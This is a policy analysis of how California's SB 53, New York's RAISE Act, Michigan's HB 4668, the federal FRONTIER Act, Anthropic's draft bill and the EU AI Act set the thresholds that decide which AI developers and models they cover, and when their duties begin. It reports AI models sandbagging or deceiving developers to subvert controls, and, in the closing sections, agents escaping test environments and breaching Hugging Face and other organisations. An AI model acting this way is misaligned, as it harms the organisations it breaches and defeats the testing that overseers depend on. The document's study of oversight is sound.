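SB 53's $500 million revenue test is based on gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The figure was $100 million until shortly before the bill passed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, and at the same time excluded all foundation models below the compute threshold.

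New York first used a cost test of $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models. The New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) valued that compute at average US cloud prices, regardless of what the developer paid, and counted only each model's final training run. The test had no time limit, so a company that passed $100 million stayed above it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, which left fewer companies with additional obligations.

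A revenue test can lag behind a fast-growing company. A laboratory whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. In New York the test also affects enforcement. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) lets the attorney general seek civil penalties when a large frontier developer fails to publish a document or report an incident. It does not give her the same power over smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

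#### Michigan

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) defines large developers by the cost of the compute used to develop their foundation models, with no threshold for revenue or amount of computation. A company qualifies if it has developed a foundation model with at least $5 million of compute and, within the past 12 months, one or more foundation models with at least $100 million of compute in total. Large developers would have to publish a safety protocol, report on their models every 90 days and hire an outside auditor every year.

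Because the bill adds up the cost of several models, it could cover a laboratory that never trains one above 10^26 operations. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, five models of 3 × 10^25 operations each would cost about $105 million. The 12-month window is a weakness because a company that develops one expensive model every 18 months could fall outside the law between models, even while millions of people use the last one. LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025), a bill tracker, shows the bill in a House committee in March 2026, although its duties were meant to start that January.

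#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed financial test is in the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. Congress has not enacted it. The bill has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
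| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

The dollar figures include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month. The large tier's thresholds therefore average about $333 million a year in AI spending, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure, and less than $17 million a year in revenue.

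The bill counts spending "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", whether a company's accounts record it immediately or spread it over several years. A company that buys $1 billion of chips for training would therefore pass the spending test at once, even if it spreads the cost over five years in its accounts. The definition covers AI of any kind, so a carmaker's work on self-driving software would count, but only if the carmaker or an affiliate had also trained a frontier model. The definition does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers.

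The higher tiers do not solve the problem of efficient models, because a developer must first cross the 10^26 compute threshold, and even then its safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. The Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation, taking account of better algorithms, but the bill gives it no power to lower them. If the same ability takes less compute every year, the compute threshold would have to fall to keep covering models with that ability.

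The bill would also displace much of state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says this preemption is aimed at closely related state statutes such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A software company with $5 billion in yearly revenue might have spent $400 million on AI in three years, including one training run above 10^26 operations. That company would owe the fuller duties in California today but would be in the lowest federal tier under the bill.

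#### How the June draft differed

Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft on 4 June to gather comments (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) had no spending test. A company was a frontier developer only if it had crossed the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year. If that revenue exceeded $500 million, the company was a large frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that state laws set no revenue condition for the lower tier, frontier developers.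 Under the draft, a laboratory with billions from investors but no sales would have had none of the duties of a frontier developer, however capable its model.

The July bill moved the $50 million condition up to the middle tier, so that such a laboratory would at least have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. It also required only developers in the very large tier to hire a licensed verifier, whereas the draft required every large frontier developer to hire one.

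### Four companies under each test

These companies are invented. Their compute costs use the same 2024 prices, at which 10^26 operations cost $70 million.

- The *large laboratory* has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It takes in $20 billion a year and spends $15 billion a year on AI.
- The *funded laboratory* has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $140 million. It spent $1.2 billion on AI last year and $2 billion over three years, nearly all from investors, and has earned $5 million in that time.
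- The *foreign developer* publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Last year it trained two, with 8 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 operations, for $105 million in total. It takes in $100 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI.
- The *fine-tuning firm* is a retailer with $30 billion in yearly revenue. It spends $1.3 billion a year on AI, mostly on forecasting and warehouse software, and used 10^24 operations to adapt another company's frontier model.

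| Test | Large laboratory | Funded laboratory | Foreign developer | Fine-tuning firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Full duties | Basic duties | Outside | Probably outside |
| RAISE Act, first version | Covered | Covered | Outside | Probably outside |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Outside |
| June federal draft | Full duties | Outside | Outside | Probably outside |
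| FRONTIER Act | Top tier | Lowest tier | Outside | Probably outside |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Covered | Covered | Outside | Probably outside |
| Invented test: 10^26 *or* $500 million in revenue | Covered | Covered | Outside | Covered |

All the tests cover the *large laboratory*.

The *funded laboratory* shows why revenue is a weak proxy. Its model was trained with twice the compute in California's threshold, yet the company does not have to publish a safety framework there or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to recommend updates so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers, a description that fits this company. The FRONTIER Act also puts the company in the lowest tier because it has not earned $50 million, even though it has spent twice the $1 billion needed for the middle tier. That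 revenue condition seems to achieve little, since a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an audit. The condition may spare some non-profit research institutes, but an explicit exemption could do that without also sparing a commercial laboratory.

Only Michigan's money test covers the *foreign developer*, because it adds the two models together. The test would be easier to apply than to enforce, since a company with no staff or assets in Michigan might ignore the fine, and people could go on downloading its models. If the developer crossed 10^26 operations and belonged to a large foreign retail group, the group's revenue would count, and the developer could owe the full duties in California. New York's act applies to frontier models "operating in whole or in part" in the state, which might include a copy that someone else runs there.

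The *fine-tuning firm*, a retailer, has more revenue than the large laboratory but did not build the model it relies on. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger probably leaves it out because their definition of covered research excludes ordinary forecasting software. The FRONTIER Act's broader definition of spending would count that software, but the Act still leaves the retailer out because it also requires a company to have trained a frontier model.

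#### Why "and" and "or" matter

The last row of the table replaces "and" with "or" in SB 53's test for full duties. Under the current wording, the retailer's revenue is irrelevant until it trains a frontier model. With "or", revenue alone would subject the retailer to the full duties, along with supermarkets, airlines and thousands of other companies that train no models. The change would help in the case of the funded laboratory, which would owe the full duties because it used more than 10^26 operations to train its model.

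A legislature can get that benefit without covering supermarkets by applying the full duties only to companies that meet a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and have either $500 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This would cover large laboratories and well-funded ones, but it would still miss a rich laboratory whose models all stay below 10^26 operations. Covering that laboratory requires a test with no compute threshold, like Michigan's or Ball and Ramakrishnan's.

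The choice between "and" and "or" has a different effect when the money test measures the cost of training. A separate Illinois bill, which would limit developers' liability, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* at a compute cost above $100 million. The first version of the RAISE Act joined the same two figures with "and". At the 2024 prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so Illinois's cost test adds no models that its compute test doesn't already cover. In the first RAISE Act, the cost test alone determined which models were covered, and it raised the effective threshold to 1.4 × 10^26. If the price of compute halved, that threshold would double to about 2.9 × 10^26 without a vote by legislators.

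### Affiliates and universities

Without a rule on affiliates, a company with $10 billion in revenue could avoid a revenue threshold by training its models in a subsidiary that sells nothing. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act therefore count the revenue of any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. The law firm Steptoe's briefing *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* says affiliates could include major investors. Whether an investor's revenue counts depends on whether it controls the developer. The revenue of a technology company that owns 80% of the developer would count, but the revenue of five funds that own 10% each probably would not.

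The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled through one. Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns the developer directly, the most obvious kind of affiliate. A court might well reject that reading, but Congress could avoid the dispute by copying California's wording. Michigan's bill has no affiliate clause, so two subsidiaries that each spent $60 million on compute might both fall outside it.

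Affiliate clauses combine companies' money but not their training compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is above 10^26, but each could argue that it did not train a frontier model by itself. New York partly addresses this by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". An earlier Senate print of the RAISE Act would also have directed courts to disregard corporate formalities when affiliates had arranged their structure to avoid liability, but the legislature dropped that clause before passing the bill.

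The opposite concern is that a revenue test will cover some organisations, such as universities, by accident. A large research university can take in well over $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. SB 53's definitions don't exempt universities, so one that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations could be a large frontier developer even if it earned nothing from AI. The FRONTIER Act's definitions don't exempt them either, but few universities would reach its $1 billion threshold for AI spending.

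The amended RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium in the state. The first version covered academic research at accredited universities anywhere, so the amendment removed the exemption for universities outside New York, although a university's location doesn't affect how dangerous its models are. The change has little practical effect for now because few universities can afford a training run of this size.

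### How high should the threshold be?

The Reason Foundation wants SB 53 to stay narrow, and David Sacks has warned that a broader federal law would burden start-ups. Analysts for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed two industry groups as opposed to SB 53, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and three more as opposed unless it was amended. Ball and Ramakrishnan also favour a high threshold, partly to spare small companies and partly because regulators have few technical staff and should spend their time on the riskiest developers.

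The argument about small companies supports a high threshold but not a revenue test in particular. None of the spending tests would cover a start-up with $5 million to spend. The funded laboratory, which has spent $2 billion, benefits from the revenue test even though it isn't small in any relevant sense.

California's legislature acknowledged that the law might leave out dangerous models. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it accepted that future models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" and that more legislation may then be needed. Legislators chose to start with the largest companies and wait for evidence about the rest.

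SB 53 does not create a public register, so outsiders have to estimate how many companies its full duties apply to. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten US firms were building frontier systems. That is a reasonable guess for the number of large frontier developers under California's law, though it leaves out foreign companies and may include firms that fail the revenue or compute test. New York should soon provide a better count. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers there must file a disclosure statement that names their main owners, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. The list won't show whether a missing company had too little revenue, trained no model above 10^26 operations or simply failed to file.

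## Could a law be triggered by capability, official designation or harm?

Compute, revenue and spending measure what went into a model. Legislators could instead base a law's trigger on what the model can do, an official's judgement of it, or the harm it might cause. These tests are closer to the danger legislators worry about but harder to apply. Current laws and bills mostly use them alongside a compute threshold.

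### Capability

A capability trigger needs a test, a score that counts as dangerous and rules for running the test. Bommasani and colleagues say the test could be a benchmark in which models look for software vulnerabilities, because a model that finds many could help with cyberattacks. They compare this with a US law that limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, as measured by laboratory tests. The comparison is imperfect because a model's score can depend heavily on how the tester runs the benchmark, while two competent laboratories will find about the same amount of lead in a toy.

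*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art, which avoids setting a fixed score. A law with this definition would cover the efficient models that a compute threshold misses. But it would stop covering a model that fell more than a year behind, even if that model could still help someone make a pathogen.

#### Which models have to take the test?

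If a law requires testing only for dangerous models, a developer has to test its model to find out whether the law requires testing. A legislature could avoid this problem by making every developer test, which would be expensive. It could also rely on whatever results developers already have, but then a developer could avoid the requirement by never testing.

A law can avoid requiring tests of every model by using the filter that Heim and Koessler proposed, in which compute determines who must test and the results determine what else the law requires. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers release 1,000 models in a year, five are dangerous, and a thorough test costs $200,000. Testing them all costs $200 million, or $40 million for each dangerous model found. If a compute threshold selects 50 models, including four of the dangerous ones, testing costs $10 million, or $2.5 million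 for each one found. Testing the other 950 models to find the fifth would cost another $190 million, which is worth paying only if that model could do enormous damage.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a design of this kind for US federal law. The first stage covers developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator would review the results. If either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the model's safeguards, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model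 already in use.

A dangerous model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would still not have to be tested. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to build a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. It does not explain how a law could use such a threshold to decide which models must be tested when their capabilities are not known until they are tested.

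#### Can a law rely on the results?

*Elicitation* means drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it tools or several attempts. Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each task on any attempt. It would score about 20% with one attempt per task, but about 89% with ten independent attempts if one success is enough to count a task as solved (1 − 0.8^10). Ten attempts may be the more realistic test, because an attacker can usually try again. If the law lets the developer decide how many attempts to allow, the developer can choose whether this model is covered.

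A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests that matter, and a model might underperform without such training if it detected that it was being tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act would both require incident reports when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during an evaluation designed to provoke it. If someone detected it, a model's deliberate failure on an ordinary test of biological knowledge might therefore count as an incident.

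Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once the questions appear in training data, a model can score well from memory, so a law triggered by the score can cover models that lack the ability being tested. When nearly every new model scores above 95%, the test can no longer distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest. A regulator could keep the questions secret and replace them often, but developers would then find it harder to predict whether the law covered their models.

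Who runs the tests matters because the results determine a developer's duties. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license the verifiers that assess the largest developers. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let evaluators certify themselves, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects such evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. In its June framework, Anthropic itself warned of this "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

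Most of the institutions that any of these schemes would need are missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that most of what a rival proposal from OpenAI would need, including definitions of its thresholds, does not exist yet.

### Official designation

An official who decides which models a law covers can consider several kinds of evidence at once, including evidence that appears after release. The European Commission has this power under Article 51 of the EU AI Act. The article classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission can designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

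The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Some describe how the developer built the model: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the compute. Others concern what the model can do, such as the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two concern its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission also considers the number of registered end-users.

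The hypothetical start-up from the discussion of compute thresholds distilled a nearly frontier-level model with 9 × 10^24 operations, too few for the presumption to apply. But if the model matched the leading models on benchmarks and had 12,000 business users in the EU, the Commission would have a good case for designating it. The start-up could request a reassessment six months after designation if it had new reasons.

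The Commission would first have to find out about the model, though, and a developer below the threshold does not have to notify it. Another difficulty is that the definition of high-impact capabilities is relative to the most advanced models. If the start-up released the same model two years later, it might be just as useful to a bioterrorist but far behind the most advanced models of the time. The Commission would then have to rely on the model's reach, and a dangerous model may have few users.

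A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the Commission, by showing that the model "exceptionally" poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. Since safeguards don't count, this mainly helps a developer whose model used a lot of compute but turned out weak.

It is unclear whether any developer has rebutted the presumption, or whether the Commission has designated a model below the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not developers' arguments for staying off it, so a rebuttal could succeed or fail without the public knowing.

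### Keeping a threshold up to date

Official designation corrects a threshold's errors one model at a time. If many capable models fall below the threshold, lawmakers need to change it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers be able to replace the metric the threshold uses as well as adjust its value.

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Can they lower it? | Can they add a different measure? |
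|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Yes, by passing a law | Yes, by passing a law |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Yes | Yes, it can add benchmarks and indicators |
| FRONTIER Act | A new Commerce Department official, by regulation after public comment | No, only raise it | No, Congress would have to |

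California's procedure is the slowest. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and if the legislature followed them that year through an ordinary bill, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, the new threshold would be six times too high when it took effect, unless legislators had allowed for the delay. At the same rate, the three to six months for objections to a delegated act would leave its threshold about 1.6 to 2.4 times too high, not counting the time the Commission takes to draft and adopt it.

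The American procedures mainly guard against over-inclusion. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains the annual review as a response to "scope creep", in which cheaper computing would bring more and more developers over the 10^26 threshold. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise its thresholds addresses the same concern. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the Act aims to reach developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The power to raise thresholds serves only half of that aim, because it can remove developers from coverage but not add them.

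Under Anthropic's June framework, an agency would review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. Hashim says the October draft is more rigid because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, objects that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve.

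### Harm

The most direct trigger is harm that has already happened. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Bommasani and colleagues favour incident reporting partly because it can alert regulators to dangers they did not foresee, and because a company bears the cost of a report only when something goes wrong. They also warn that reporting can be patchy even where it is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Another limitation is that a report made after a catastrophe cannot help regulators prevent that catastrophe.

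Frontier laws therefore also refer to harm that might happen, and they define it with numbers.

| Law or proposal | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | What the numbers help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Which risks a large developer must assess and plan for |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | Which risks it must plan for, and when it may not release a model |
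| New York RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Much the same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act | 50 or more | $1 billion or more | Which risks it must assess, and when the government may suspend a model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | When the government may have a model blocked |

The numbers are nearly identical, but they apply only to harm from certain causes. In SB 53, the harm must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime, or escapes human control. The FRONTIER Act's list is similar, and both definitions exclude harm from information publicly available elsewhere. Anthropic's draft is narrower. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only bioweapons, escape from the developer's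 control and cyberattacks as grounds for blocking a model, which seems to leave out help with a chemical weapon.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also require the harm to come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to attack 200 hospitals one after another, causing $10 million in damage at each, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that each attack was a separate incident and that none was catastrophic.

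#### The same numbers with different effects

In SB 53, the harm thresholds determine which dangers a large developer must consider. If they are too high, its published safety framework may omit some serious dangers, though the company can still choose to cover them. In Anthropic's draft, the thresholds limit when the government can block a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) jokes that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would apparently be acceptable. Officials could not use the bill to stop a model likely to kill 40 people, however strong their evidence.

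Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the numbers came directly from California law. This is a weak defence, since California chose them for a planning and disclosure law. Cimino added that the draft would not excuse companies from liability for smaller harms or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public, and he accepted that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agrees that the numbers are too high, but regards them as a compromise from a time when industry had more bargaining power.

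#### Does an imminence test act too late?

Under Anthropic's draft, the risk must also be foreseeable and imminent. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal court in Washington, DC to block the model. No other federal agency could suspend it. Under the June framework, a significant risk was enough, and imminence mattered only for emergency measures.

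An imminence test fits a dam that is about to burst better than it fits a model that people might misuse at any time. Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 20,000 deaths a year, but the chance of disaster on any given day is about one in 18,000, so the developer could truthfully tell a court on any day that disaster was not imminent. The problem is worse if the developer plans to publish the model for anyone to download, because no court can recall the copies after publication, and until then an attack may still be many months away.

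Critics also object to the procedure. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law, partly because the draft would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

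The reply is that a power to switch off a company's main product invites abuse. An administration could threaten to use it against a developer it disliked, and the threat alone might be enough. Cimino therefore argues that courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that "the power never gets used when it's needed". He compares the draft to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz shares the concern about abuse but rejects the comparison, because some AI accidents could be irreversible. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue in court afterwards. He thinks the government has already done this once, to Anthropic's Fable 5, in an improvised way that damaged relations with US allies. He believes a formal procedure would be better.

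The FRONTIER Act comes closer to what he wants. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model without going to court first, on a preliminary finding of "present or impending" catastrophic risk. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

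These limits reduce the scope for abuse but do not remove it. A company that earns $20 billion a year from one model would lose about $2.5 billion in a 45-day suspension, which is more than enough to make the threat of one effective. Still, the company can survive a mistaken suspension and challenge it, while a mistaken refusal to suspend could kill a great many people. That favours letting the government act first, under strict time limits. But the FRONTIER Act would not fully solve the problem of the pandemic model, because a steady 2% risk may not be "impending" either.

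Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's provisions on state law and to clarify that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Cimino offered only to keep discussing blocking.

### Why combine triggers?

In their report, Bommasani and colleagues argue for combining triggers because no single measurement captures all the ways developers and models differ. Companies spend very different amounts on their models, and the models vary even more in ability and risk. Developers also release them in different ways, to very different numbers of users. A threshold also turns a risk that rises gradually into a yes-or-no answer, and it favours whatever is easy to measure.

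Older laws combine tests in ways that AI laws could copy. The US Clean Air Act requires permits for chemical plants and certain other facilities that could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year, but sets the threshold at 250 tons for all other facilities. An AI law could likewise set a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data, as President Biden's executive order did. US workplace-safety rules exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury records, but those firms must still follow the safety rules themselves. An AI law could similarly exempt small developers from yearly audits but still require them to report serious accidents.

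## Do the laws reach models that have not been released?

The duties under each trigger also begin at a particular moment, which may be the start of training, the first use inside the company, release, sale or a decision about a person. A model can meet every compute and revenue threshold and carry no duties until then. Timing became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organisations' computer systems. California law requires large developers to plan for dangers inside the company, but it did not require a report of the best-known breach. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers such tests.

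Developers may use a model internally before releasing it, or never release it and instead use it to write code or help train later models. Both are *internal use*. The period before release can be long. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release (Pistillo 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

### When each law's duties begin

California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, makes a company a frontier developer once it "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The threshold of 10^26 operations includes computing power the company intends to use, so it can qualify before it has used that much. Once it qualifies, it must report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

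A large frontier developer must also publish a framework that covers "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. California's public records law does not apply to the summaries. The developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party, so it would never have to publish one for a model it kept in-house. Sharing a model with a third party mainly for development or evaluation doesn't trigger the requirement either.

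The hypothetical laboratory that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but earned almost nothing would not have to provide the summaries either. It could use that model for years to design better ones, and the state might hear nothing about it unless a critical safety incident occurred.

Connecticut's frontier provisions start even earlier, when a company intends to train a model above the threshold, but they only protect whistleblowers.

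The FRONTIER Act would require similar summaries, though a federal official would have to approve any schedule change. Large developers would have to register to develop a frontier model. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power that covers the "development, deployment, or internal use of a frontier model", including models that nobody outside the company can use. SB 53 gives no official a comparable power.

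The EU Act is built around products. Its article on scope covers "placing on the market" and "putting into service" for AI systems. Putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so a company that builds a résumé ranker only for its own recruiters in Paris puts a high-risk system into service without selling anything. For general-purpose models, the article on scope mentions only placing on the market.

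State decision laws apply when a system is used in decisions about people, whether or not the system has been released. Colorado's new act applies when a tool's output is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a job or loan. It would not cover an agent breaking into a server, because that involves no such decision. But if a laboratory used an unreleased model to rank its Colorado job applicants after 1 January 2027, it would have to give them the same notices as an employer that bought its software.

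| Moment | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | FRONTIER Act (not enacted) | State decision laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts | Basic duties, plus a framework from large developers | Risk duties, as the Commission reads the Act | Much the same, plus registration of large developers | Nothing |
| Staff use the model | Confidential summaries from large developers | Disputed | Confidential summaries, possible suspension | Nothing, unless it affects a decision such as hiring |
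| Model enters outside systems but injures nobody | Usually no report | Report, if the Act applies and the incident is serious | Report within 72 hours | Nothing |
| Release | Transparency report | All duties | Transparency report | Nothing until someone uses it for a decision |

### The test-environment incidents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents were built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, and had left their test environment during an internal evaluation. According to OpenAI's later technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

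Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

#### What US law required

Before the breach, SB 53 required OpenAI to have and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, if those models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Breaking its own framework could cost a company up to $1 million per violation. But the framework has to address only catastrophic risk, so a badly contained test that threatened smaller losses might not violate the framework or SB 53.

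The statute's wording explains why California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. Loss of control is a critical safety incident only when it causes "death or bodily injury". Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.

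Anthropic's Sam McCandlish instead attributed the law's failure to cover the case to the 10^26 threshold. He may be right that the models fell below it, and SB 53 only encourages reports about such models. But even with a threshold of 10^25, the injury requirement would still have excused OpenAI from reporting. California would have to change both clauses to be sure of receiving a report of the next case.

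The FRONTIER Act keeps the compute threshold but treats any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had enough information to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Whether OpenAI would have met that deadline depends on when it realised that its own agents were responsible. The Commerce Department would have had more trouble suspending the models, because it would need to find an imminent risk of catastrophe, and the breach of one platform falls far short of that. The department could argue that an agent able to escape one test might do far worse if it escaped another.

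The wider definition could also produce a very large number of reports, and the bill requires an official to review every one that a developer submits. MacCarthy and Beier cite a news report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. If 20,000 of these counted as loss of control and an official spent an hour on each, reading them would occupy about a dozen full-time staff for a year. The bill would benefit from a definition of "loss of control", which it lacks.

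#### What EU law required

The European Commission told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce each model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that reading, OpenAI and Anthropic had these duties before their tests began. After the tests, Article 55 would require them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the provision).

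OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged another case, from May, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, and OpenAI failed to submit a required report. If the Commission thinks that report was required, it can't believe that the Act exempts everything a developer does while testing.

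### The dispute over the research exemption

As quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. A separate exemption covers models and systems that exist solely for scientific research. Companies can argue that Article 2(8) clearly covers the summer's tests because they took place before release.

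One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. But the companies planned contained tests, and an accident can have real-world effects without turning the experiment into the kind of real-world test the drafters had in mind.

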